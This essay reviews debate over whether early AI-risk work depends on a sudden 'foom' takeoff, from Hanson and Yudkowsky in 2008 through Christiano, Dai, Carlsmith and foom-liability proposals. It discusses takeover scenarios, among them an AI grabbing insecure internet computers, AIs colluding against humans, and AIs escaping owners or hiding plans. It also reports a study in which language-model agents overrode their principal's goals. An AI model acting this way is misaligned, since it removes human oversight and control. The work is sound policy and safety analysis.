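# Robin Hanson's "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now": does the case for early AI safety work depend on a sudden takeoff?

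## What is "foom", and what did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

Foom, or a local intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical event in which one initially small artificial intelligence (AI) project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated its likelihood at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who also spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that works on making advanced AI safe. In August 2017, Hanson argued that the possibility of a foom is the main reason for society to work on AI risk now rather than later.

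In Hanson's 2017 account, a foom starts with a single AI system and a small supporting team, both with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's design and applies it, which improves the system so much that team and AI together soon find several related innovations, and these improve it again. (Hanson allows a second route, in which the system grows past some natural threshold and gains abilities out of proportion to its size.) Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less in the meantime. Eventually the system outdoes the whole outside world in at least one key task. That task might be theft, meaning taking resources from others while protecting its own, or innovation, meaning making itself still more capable. Either would let it gather resources until it had in effect taken over the world. Hanson says the whole process would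 take hours to months.

Someone can think that machines will eventually be far smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that an economy full of smart machines will grow much faster than ours, and still think a foom very unlikely. Hanson comes close to holding the last of these views. In 2008 he guessed that the next great change in economic growth would leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. But he doubts that a team that starts small could get far ahead of everyone else, including the other teams working on the same thing.

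### One team against everyone else

In a post from 18 November 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky both accepted. They agreed, he thought, that machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it "friendly", Yudkowsky's term for AI whose values are good for humanity. Their largest disagreement was about how likely a single hand-coded system was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%.

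Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and then suddenly take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart had foreseen a remarkable amount, his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

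Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making the tool 50% better makes the team only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the team's performance, the same improvement makes the team 25% better. Better text editing helps with only a small part of the mental work of research, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own reasoning would be working on nearly all of it.

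This exchange involves two properties of technical progress that are easy to confuse. *Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Hanson argued that the more quality depends on a few crucial choices, the further the best competitor can get ahead of the others. *Locality* is the degree to which rapid progress stays inside one project instead of spreading to many. Leaks and shared standards reduce locality. A foom needs locality as well as speed, because a large jump that every rival can soon copy would not put any one project in charge of the world.

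Yudkowsky based his case for locality on the AI of 2008, when programs built on different designs could not exchange what they had learned. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form concepts in effectively different languages, and a programmer writing a new system found it easier to give it raw data than to import another system's knowledge. He concluded that an AI's improvements to itself would stay within that system and compound. Hanson thought this described research prototypes. New technologies tend to appear in many styles and then converge, and those who keep using unusual standards become marginal. He expected commercial AI to converge in the same way.

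In a post of 7 December, Hanson called locality the real point of disagreement and tied it to a distinction between architecture and content. A system's *architecture* is its most important, least modular features, and its *content* is its many small, modular ones. If a large community of developers followed common architectural standards and their AIs improved mostly by accumulating content, the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly, but Hanson found it hard to see how one project could get far ahead. He later compared minds with cities. Someone could lay out a better-planned New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is good mostly because of the people and activity already in it.

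Yudkowsky believed nearly the opposite. He thought intelligence was mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights. He later guessed that the field needed about ten more major insights, and was sure the number was neither one nor a thousand.

### Twenty insights, twenty orders of magnitude

Hanson tried to put numbers on this. He imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which made a system twice as effective, just enough for it to find the next. Twenty doublings would make the system about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as effective, which he wrote would still be nowhere near enough.

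Hanson gave his reason three days later. He read Yudkowsky as claiming that an AI could go from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week, and he guessed this meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>. He was measuring something like economic output. The world holds about 10<sup>10</sup> people, so an AI able to take it over would have to be about ten orders of magnitude beyond a single human, and it would presumably start far below one. Hanson called the total sixty doublings, but it is closer to sixty-six, or one every two and a half hours for a week. His twenty insights would cover only six of the twenty orders of magnitude.

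Yudkowsky thought twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded wrong, except perhaps at the very end. He suggested some number of years to push the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology (here, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, including more machinery), and then further orders of magnitude after that.

This correction makes the numerical gap between Hanson and Yudkowsky smaller than their headline figures suggest. Hanson had presented twenty doublings as hopelessly few, but they multiply a quantity by about a million, which is six orders of magnitude and the top of Yudkowsky's range. The bottom of the range, two orders, takes fewer than seven doublings. The two may not have been measuring the same thing, since Hanson meant something like economic output and Yudkowsky seems to have meant improvement in the AI itself.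 Yudkowsky's version also relies heavily on nanotechnology for the rest.

The correction doesn't answer Hanson's other objection. He wanted evidence that many powerful architectural insights could be found in quick succession. In AI research, he saw endless variations on a few old architectural ideas, and systems with too little content.

### Why Yudkowsky expected a threshold

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting foom was feedback. He argued that for most of history, whatever did the improving stayed roughly fixed while its products got better. Natural selection shaped human brains, which went on to produce science, but brains did not redesign natural selection and science did not rewire the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the system that makes the improvements, so each gain could help it make the next.

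Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, total earnings grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, the rate of growth depends on how much there is already, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *y* = *e<sup>mt</sup>*. Technology made by unchanging human brains already seems to improve roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky expected that if the minds making the technology could also improve themselves, progress would either become faster still, which is foom, or level off. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules, but after a while it ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky thought progress would be steady enough for people to keep up with only if diminishing returns set in at just the right rate.

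In a pile of uranium, each fission sets off, on average, some number *k* of further fissions. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. Adding more uranium can raise *k* above one without any change in the physics. Yudkowsky thought that an AI improving itself only slowly might cross a similar threshold if it got much more computing power, for instance by taking over poorly defended machines on the internet.

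Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that in any economy dozens of factors speed one another up, and the total is usually ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model with only two factors that reinforce each other can show growth going to infinity, but a real foom needs a feedback loop much stronger than all the effects that damp it. This is a fair complaint about the equations, though Yudkowsky never claimed that they could predict an actual trajectory. He used them to argue that past trends were a poor guide.

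Yudkowsky used the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence from nature. The two species diverged only about five million years ago, share some 95% of their DNA and have much the same brain areas. A human brain has around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together can't match one human, and no number of them can do science. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that a few final design changes can produce an enormous leap. He called it only a light suggestion, because five million years is long enough for many adaptations.

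Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this again in June 2011, live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson argued that humans pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned and so accumulate culture. That was a large gain, but he saw no reason to expect a series of others like it. The comparison by itself shows only that one great leap happened, not whether it came from better brains or from what those brains could pass on.

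The audience that night voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. The vote went from 45–40 for Yudkowsky's side to 33–32 against it. This shift means little because twenty people had stopped voting, as a commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out.

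Hanson did grant one route to a sudden local advantage, though he thought it relatively unlikely. He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, computer models of scanned human brains. An emulation would go from useless to as capable as a person once it worked. If computing was cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once.

### Warning time, and the AIs as a group

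In his wrap-up post of December 2008, Hanson briefly made a point that bears directly on what he argued nine years later. He said Yudkowsky's claim was urgent mostly because most of the world, including most AI researchers, disagreed with it. If they agreed, governments would probably regulate AI development as severely as nuclear weapons. On this view, people would largely deal with a danger they could see coming. The scenario that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky was frightening because it had no stage at which the AI was both visible and still weak enough to stop.

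Four days later Yudkowsky listed his positions and relaxed the one on speed. He wrote that his core argument did not require a foom within a week and would hold equally well if the foom took two years. A processor running at two billion cycles per second completes about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and 10<sup>17</sup> in two years, and he saw nothing special about the timescale on which humans think. Hanson answered that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unprecedented.

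By this point the disagreement was as much about secrecy as about speed. Outsiders would be about as helpless in a two-year foom that nobody noticed as in a one-week foom, but less helpless if the two-year foom happened in public. Hanson's 2017 definition covers only takeoffs lasting hours to months, so it excludes a two-year foom.

Yudkowsky raised the other objection in a comment under the wrap-up post. He said Hanson was leaving out a weak point in his case, since it is much easier to argue that AIs will not zoom ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not zoom ahead of humans. If the AIs had no built-in regard for human life, he argued, they would gain by jointly cutting out people, who by their standards would be as slow as statues and contribute nothing. He thought it would be trivial for them to agree to do so. This objection does not require locality, so Hanson could be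 right that no single project would break away and humans could still lose everything.

Hanson replied that most economists would disagree. He argued that large-scale coordination depends on institutions such as property rights, which AIs would need to keep the peace among themselves, and that it would be hard to exterminate humans while leaving those institutions intact. He also asked why anyone should assume that AIs not explicitly designed to be friendly would be purely selfish.

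## Why does Hanson think that only foom justifies AI-risk work now?

Hanson's 2017 argument, on Overcoming Bias, starts from organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are much more powerful than most individuals and, he says, smarter too, yet they remain largely under control. None has destroyed the world so far, and small ones can usually survive alongside large ones. He sees no obvious reason why organisations that rely heavily on AI should be different. The argument has roughly these steps:

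1. People who create organisations and complex technical systems already have good reason to keep control of them. If they lose control, they lose what they invested and may face lawsuits and retaliation.
2. When an organisation goes wrong anyway, law, competition, social norms and politics usually limit the harm to everyone else.
3. We understand very little about the designs and motives of future AI systems, so we can leave most problems with them until they appear.
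4. Society at large therefore has little reason to work on AI risk now, unless AI could escape the usual restraints altogether.
5. A foom would let it escape them. The rest of the world might be unable to check such a system, so safety would depend much more on its initial design.
6. The only other main reason for society to worry now is a wish to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one, which Hanson considers very hard and not obviously worth doing.
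7. So someone who thinks a foom unlikely may have to put a much lower value on AI-risk work now.

In Hanson's account, people who feel hurt by a rogue organisation can accuse its owners and managers of breaking the law, or stop dealing with it. Bystanders may punish it informally for violating norms, and political coalitions can shut it out and turn governments against it. These restraints don't require outsiders to approve the organisation's actions in advance or to know its motives in detail, whereas many proposals for controlling AI involve prior approval or the design of motives. Hanson admits that the usual restraints sometimes fail, as in wars and revolutions.

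The comparison with organisations is less reassuring if AI will far surpass them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later post in which Hanson used the same comparison, grants that large organisations are somewhat superintelligent. But it predicts that AI will go much further, and concludes that we can learn very little about managing AI from our success in managing groups of humans. Organisations also consist of people, who can refuse orders or leak them, and one staffed mostly by AIs might lack that safeguard. However, the reply also treats the possibility that software will rapidly surpass human abilities as a huge crux, and to that extent it supports Hanson's view that much of the case for AI-risk work now depends on foom.

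### Who should worry, and how much

Hanson accepts that anyone introducing a new kind of AI should consider the risk of losing control of it. But he doubts that the rest of society should be much concerned, especially decades or centuries before such systems exist.

The value of early work also depends on how likely a foom is. In 2008, Hanson gave his own estimate as under 1% and Yudkowsky's as over 10%. If early work could help only in a foom, it would be more than ten times as valuable on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Hanson's. But even a small chance of losing the whole world may justify some spending, and Hanson doesn't say how low the probability must be before society should stop.

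His claim about builders' incentives has a gap that he had already noticed. On 5 December 2008, in his debate with Yudkowsky, he wrote that the makers of an extremely destructive AI might capture more of the gains from its cooperation than they would bear of the losses from its rebellion. He thought this might justify wider regulation, though he considered failure more likely to come from builders overestimating their control. Neither problem requires a foom. A company could do far more damage than it could pay for without coming close to ruling the world.

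On 4 August 2017 Hanson added a Twitter poll to his post, asking why AI risk might be a priority now. He offered three answers: foom; value drift, in which the default future has bad values; and collapse, in which property rights fail. The post does not include vote totals.

Foom and value drift correspond to the two exceptions in his argument, but collapse does not. Someone who chose it would expect the law to stop protecting people even though no single AI had taken over, and so would be denying that the usual restraints will keep working. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 warning that AIs as a group might cut humans out. Hanson has remained unconvinced, and in 2022 he called it quite implausible that all AGIs would naturally join forces to defeat the checks that competition provides. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as people can.)

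### Controlling future generations

Value drift is gradual change in the values that govern the world, until they differ greatly from today's. Hanson regards it as an old problem, since each generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next. The old can save for a comfortable retirement, but wills and contracts have never been enough to keep them in control.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, Hanson explained why he saw nothing fundamentally new about AI here. He expected the first AIs to match human values in many ways, because people would build them to serve human ends. Their values might drift later, but so might those of our human descendants. Human values have already changed enormously, and unless something limits the change, he said, we should model it as a random walk, which can end up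 arbitrarily far from where it began. In 2022, he argued that people who fear this should try to slow change in general rather than focus so much on AI.

Yudkowsky had challenged Hanson on this in 2008, asking what good he expected to find in a future where hardly anyone shared his values, since it would seem to contain very little that he valued. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a future change, he said that emulations might be only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them were still alive, which did not seem terrible to him. This fairly gentle example doesn't settle whether there are changes he would regard as a disaster, which Yudkowsky had also asked.

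The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to this question in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, responding to a later version of Hanson's view. Hanson had accused people worried about AI of treating AIs as a hostile "other" while ignoring how different future humans will be. Carlsmith supposes that Hanson is right about the humans, and that their values would drift until we would find the world they made worthless, even after full reflection. In that case, anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to exert *more* control over it, not to accept drift because AI is only one of several sources.

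Hanson has likened such control to brainwashing. Carlsmith replies with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder to another button, which creates Bill, who has recognisable moral principles. Carlsmith's point is that nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. He adds that steering the future need not mean locking in today's opinions, since we can leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection.

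Hanson also reminds his readers that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any beings will be glad to have the values they have. He would ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make us more like them. Perhaps someone could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, in which case preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

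Carlsmith does share the discomfort about controlling people who do not yet exist, and he thinks AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend, should take it seriously. His reply weakens Hanson's claim that the goal is not obviously worth pursuing, but it mostly does not address Hanson's claim that the goal is very hard, or the question of when to start.

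### What we gain by waiting

In the 2019 interview, Hanson gave two reasons for leaving a problem until later. We will know more about it, and if we save our resources now, we will have more to spend. He repeated the second reason in 2022, writing that money invested now would buy far more analysis later. At a 5% annual return, for instance, a fund would grow about 130-fold in a century. Early work has to offer some special advantage to make up for this, such as the chance to influence a decision that people can't influence later.

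Hanson imagined people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction, to show how little anyone may know in advance. He said it would have been silly to build a field of experts on nuclear conflict back then, because the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until someone needs it. The abstract of Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, makes the same point about cars and international courts.

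Hanson thinks that analysing possible accidents is almost never useful for a system that exists only as a sparse, abstract description. He accepts that engineers analyse accidents that never happen, but they do so with a particular design to work from. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, go through the ways a strut might break or a pipe burst, and change the design accordingly. Car crashes are small and local enough that people could wait for real ones and learn from them.

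The case for waiting also depends on how much warning there will be. Suppose that AGI will arrive in 200 years on average. If progress is as lumpy as possible, AGI arrives all at once, without any earlier sign that it is close. The chance of its arriving is then 0.5% every year, or about 5% over ten years (1 − 0.995<sup>10</sup>). Hanson grants that a 0.5% yearly chance is high enough to justify doing something now.

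If progress consists of many small steps, the total time varies much less. Hanson suggests that the total might be 10% shorter or longer than expected, which would put AGI between 180 and 220 years away. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then close to zero, although the average hasn't changed.

Hanson thinks the evidence favours progress in small steps. Academic citations are distributed in much the same way in every field, and the most cited papers account for a relatively small share of the total. The best locomotives since about 1800 improved in jumps, but the largest jumps were a small part of the overall improvement. AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind beat a leading Go player in 2016, looked to him like a lump of progress, but one consistent with the previous seventy years of computing. Citations are rather indirect evidence, since they measure how much other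 researchers use an idea, not how much it improves a machine.

The 200-year example addresses lumpiness but not locality. If AGI arrived without warning and every large laboratory could build it within weeks, there would be no foom, but people would still have no time to prepare. Hanson's argument for waiting therefore requires progress to be fairly smooth as well as widely shared, and AGI to be far off. If AGI were expected in 20 years on average, smooth progress would bring it in 18 to 22 years, and the right time to start would depend on how long the preparations take.

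### A core of ten to a hundred people

Hanson still thinks some people should work on AI risk. He told AI Impacts that even when it is too early to work on a problem, some people should be asking whether the time has come, which requires knowing the subject. He thought a dozen people might be fine. For thinking abstractly about what could go wrong, he thought ten might be enough and a hundred probably would be. A hundred would be easier to justify if their work also advanced other fields, such as decision theory. He would also like a system that tracks AI progress and alerts people when it is time to build up the field.

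None of this applies to problems that already exist, and he was happy for people to work on computer security and deepfakes straight away.

Hanson objected less to the number of researchers working on AI risk than to the attention it got from everyone else who thinks seriously about the future. He wanted those other thinkers to explore many more scenarios, roughly in proportion to how likely each one was, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. He imagined a book about the future with only one of its twenty chapters on AI risk.

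He also worried about crying wolf. If people keep hearing that dangerous AI is about to arrive and it doesn't, they may not listen when it does. He said that enthusiasts have been announcing for fifty years that the time for space colonisation is now, and the public has learned to ignore them. A hundred experts could explain that they are talking about a small chance of something very bad, but Hanson doubted that they could control the message once a hundred thousand fans had joined in. This problem arises only if the early warnings look false. If visible problems soon confirmed them, people would be more likely to listen to later ones.

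### Making the owners pay

AI developers could do more harm to others than they themselves stand to lose, and Hanson's main answer to this gap is liability. In December 2008 he compared them to owners of pit bulls, writing that we should let people raise pit bulls only if they can pay enough damages when the dogs hurt their neighbours. AI developers should likewise have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for plausible harms. They and their insurers would then have reason to test for dangers and to slow down when necessary.

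Ordinary insurance can't cover the end of the world, because nobody would be left to sue. Hanson addressed this problem in *Foom Liability*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias. He expects many near misses for every foom that kills everyone, because such a disaster requires many things to go wrong together. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the abilities to do lasting damage. If owners had to pay more for nearer misses, they would also work harder to prevent the worst case.

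He proposed *strict liability*, under which owners pay for harm even if they were careful. The law already treats keepers of tigers and users of dynamite this way. Owners would have to carry insurance, and the damages would follow a formula:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F<sup>N</sup>*

Here *D* is the amount owed, *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed positive sum, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, stole other people's property, or was monitored negligently by its owners.

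Hanson did not specify values for *M* and *F*. If *M* were $10 million and *F* were 2, an AI that did $1 million of harm would cost its owners $22 million with one condition present, $88 million with three, and about $2.8 billion with all eight.

One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that a company that caught its AI trying to escape would keep quiet about it. One reply was that companies would still try to prevent near misses, since they could not count on hiding them all. Another reader argued that people who expect a foom don't expect near misses. They think a sufficiently smart AI would wait until it was almost certain to succeed, and that it would be improving so fast that the wait would be short. If so, the penalties would help least in a foom, the scenario that prompted them. Yudkowsky nevertheless said he could see the penalties helping if they applied worldwide.

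Peter McCluskey at first thought foom insurance amounted to a near-total ban on AGI, but came to support it in Bayesian Investor's *Foom Liability* (2023). He would require the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He guessed that this would supply only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because some accidents would cost more than any company could pay. However, he worried most about overconfident developers, who would dismiss the risk of extinction but still respond to the price of insuring against a medium-sized accident. He gave foom insurance a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he considered a lot given how precarious the situation looked.

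Legal scholars have proposed similar measures. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AI-risk podcast AXRP, Weil pointed out that a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. He would therefore use punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends wider punitive damages for the United States, along with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for businesses could make insurance so expensive that it harms the people it is meant to protect.

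Foom liability is slightly at odds with the advice to wait, because legislators would have to define the eight conditions and pass the law before the near misses began, which is itself early AI-risk work. Hanson offered the scheme as a compromise between people with very different estimates of the risk, one that would help a lot if a foom was likely and impose little burden if it wasn't.

### The question Hanson asked in 2022

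A year earlier, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson had asked his critics what he was missing. He described a future in which many competing suppliers sell gradually improving AI systems of similar ability. If an AI that scheduled a firm's taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its resources, but human managers and generals also stage coups, and societies have ways of dealing with them.

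By this time Hanson was framing his test in terms of lumpiness, or how much progress comes in large jumps. Single technologies often improve in jumps, he wrote, but the jumps average out over a category as broad as energy or transport, and "mental tasks" is broader still. He argued that a few insights suddenly transforming that whole category would be unlike anything in the history of innovation. He was puzzled that so many AI risk experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios but still thought AI risk work was terribly important to pursue now. He asked why early efforts to design controls for AI would be especially valuable if AI isn't unusually lumpy.

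## Are there good reasons to start early without a foom?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, drafted an answer to Hanson in August 2017, the month of Hanson's post, but didn't publish it until 2019. In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, he gave four reasons to hurry, none of which requires one project to outgrow the rest of the world:

1. Property rights may not hold once AIs are far more capable than people. If so, it makes little difference whether the intelligence explosion is local or global.
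2. Aligned AIs may be unable to catch up with unaligned ones. Alignment is an extra constraint on a design, and Dai expects it to be costly both in building a system and in running it. If the first human-level AIs aren't aligned, aligned ones may never become competitive.
3. AIs' control of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by ours. Even with secure property rights, human values could be left with a very small share of the universe before anyone has solved the problem.
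4. Superintelligent AIs may arrive soon after human-level ones have made the difficulty of alignment obvious. They could probably bend people's beliefs with new kinds of propaganda, cults and philosophical arguments, and Dai did not know how he would secure his own mind without an equally capable AI on his side.

Dai doesn't assume that the takeoff is local, but he still assumes much of its speed. His worries about the economy and persuasion both depend on changes that are fast by human standards. Hanson could accept this, since he expects an AI economy to double every month or so. The worry about catching up is the most direct reason to start before advanced AI exists, because the mistake may be impossible to repair afterwards. One commenter objected, much as Hanson had, that builders already have good reason to keep their AIs controllable, but thought that full value alignment was a different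 and probably much harder task.

### Would the damage stay local?

Other people had complained to Hanson privately that he was ignoring worries that didn't involve foom. He responded later in 2017 with *An Outside View of AI Control*, which describes a mostly peaceful world where software does nearly all the jobs and innovation is about as lumpy as it is today.

Most software in that world would have narrow tasks. A narrow system can do its job badly, or an enemy can seize it, but doing the job very well adds little danger. AI-risk researchers worry about systems that work very effectively towards the wrong goal. Hanson thought this was mainly a danger in broad tasks such as investment, management, law and governance, and that people would know to concentrate their control efforts there. When those efforts failed, the victims would mostly be the people involved. For example, customers of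 an AI matchmaker would go on bad dates, and investors in a firm run by AI might lose their money.

Hanson expected such a world to suffer from waste and parasites, as ours does, while people still got more of what they wanted than before. He admitted that harmful design features can become entrenched, but thought it could be worth paying a lot to change them later. He also conceded, in Dai's favor, that "local" failures grow as people coordinate on larger scales, and that when the world speeds up, those who don't keep up face more danger unless faster allies protect them.

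One of Hanson's own examples shows that a "local" failure could still be very large. He wrote that if citizens let an AI tell the police whom to jail, they may suffer in jail or from crime that isn't deterred. That failure could affect a whole country, including everyone who had voted against the policy. Hanson also assumes from the start that the world is mostly peaceful, whereas Dai's first reason for urgency is that the peace may not last.

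In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark offered a different argument for acting early. It opens with a story in which a small team's AI redesigns itself four times in five hours and takes over the world over the following months. Hanson's review, *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, treated this scenario as the core of the book. Hanson acknowledged in *An Outside View of AI Control* that Tegmark denied relying on foom.

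A passage Hanson quotes supports Tegmark's denial. People learned to use fire safely by making mistakes, and only later invented fire extinguishers, alarms and fire departments. Tegmark argues that technology will eventually become powerful enough that a single accident could outweigh all its benefits, so we should rely less on trial and error. This is why society spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety.

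Hanson doubted that there was any general trend towards needing more precaution, and said that excessive regulation had arguably killed nuclear power. He said Tegmark was treating AI as an extreme outlier, a technology that could kill everyone the first time anything went wrong. Hanson is right that the argument depends on an accident of roughly that size, but a single project wouldn't have to cause it, since thousands of organisations could install systems with the same flaw.

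### Smarter agents and the child king

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described in 2019 how a catastrophe might happen without a foom. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. It can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Companies might therefore raise profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces might reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. People might never all agree at any one time that things had gone wrong. Meanwhile, systems that happened to seek influence would tend to gain it, and eventually many of them might fail together in a way that humans couldn't recover from.

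In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson treated this as a principal–agent problem. A principal pays an agent but can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can keep some extra benefit, called an agency rent, and the principal gets less than expected. Hanson thought these losses should grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AIs let us do twice as much, we might lose twice as much to them and still come out ahead. He knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency to support the idea that better agents could leave the principal worse off. The economic models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are usually modest.

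He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers. He thought it was far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter advisers.

Christiano replied that the child does worse when the king next door gets smarter advisers, because to keep up, the child has to defer more to advisers whose work has become too complex to follow. Christiano also pointed out that in the standard models the principal is perfectly rational too. A principal who is less intelligent than the agent should have much the same effect as an agent with private information, which is what creates agency losses. Hanson answered that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't show huge added rents. He wanted Christiano to produce a model that did.

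Christiano's point about the neighbouring king seems to me the most important one in this exchange, because it removes the principal's safest option, which is to hire no one. In a standard model, that option ensures the principal can't end up worse off than without an agent. But a country or company whose rivals have handed their decisions to AI may not be able to refuse. Christiano did not offer a formal model, so he left the size of the effect open.

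Hanson and Christiano also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe. Hanson accepted that AIs might earn more than humans, save, and eventually own most capital, but he called this a separate and well-known concern. Christiano said this wasn't very different from the outcome he had described, in which humans lose any real ability to influence where society is going. Someone who wants human values to shape the future has reason to worry about that outcome, even if someone who mainly wants humans to have a comfortable retirement can be fairly relaxed about it.

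Economists S. Phelps and R. Ranson later tested language models directly, and one of them reported the results in 2023 under Hanson's post. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The result shows that the conflict can arise in AI systems, but not that it worsens as they get smarter.

### Atlantis

Hanson's other argument is that AIs will compete with one another. He developed it in 2022 in *Linkpost*, a forum discussion of his question of why society shouldn't wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought AIs would find it natural to side with each other against humans, as humans did against horses. Hanson replied that horses didn't build humans or bring each human into horse society as a particular horse's servant.

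Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, so the Europeans can land only with permission. A religious law lets the Atlanteans use European technology but forbids them to understand it. This law represents humans' inability to keep up with AI. The Atlanteans hire European servants and craftsmen in growing numbers, and by 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy, including research. Everything has happened gradually and on Atlantean terms, but Kokotajlo thought it very implausible, given the history of colonialism, that the Atlanteans would still be in control.

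The Europeans in this story share a background that AIs from rival companies might lack. Kokotajlo replied that European colonisers often ganged up on native peoples while fighting one another, and that many AIs may have similar values because they are copies of the same underlying model. The story is an analogy, so we can't use it to estimate how likely AIs are to cooperate. But it shows why a gradual start in a subordinate role is not much of a guarantee of safety.

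### Can later money replace earlier time?

Even if all these dangers are real, it may still be better to prepare for them later. Hanson made this point to Christiano and in the comments under Dai's post. He wrote that solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources, not time. Whether change is fast or slow, waiting still makes sense if there is enough warning and resources can move quickly enough.

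Several commenters doubted that money could make up for lost time. One noted that putting a thousand times more resources into some sciences had produced far less than a thousand times more progress. Another compared alignment to inventing general relativity, which fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have done in Einstein's place and fifty Einsteins wouldn't have done fifty times faster. A third argued more optimistically that if alignment needs a single breakthrough that a small team can make, as public-key encryption did, then many independent teams working at once should improve the odds roughly in proportion to their number.

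Dai argued that the advice to save doesn't suit researchers, because not working on alignment today doesn't create more researchers later. A funder can save, but money will probably be plentiful once the danger is obvious, and turning it into qualified people will be as hard then as it is now. Hanson replied that if no one could move anything from one time to another, there was nothing to debate. But there was still something to debate because, as Dai said, people could move money or talent to a different cause today.

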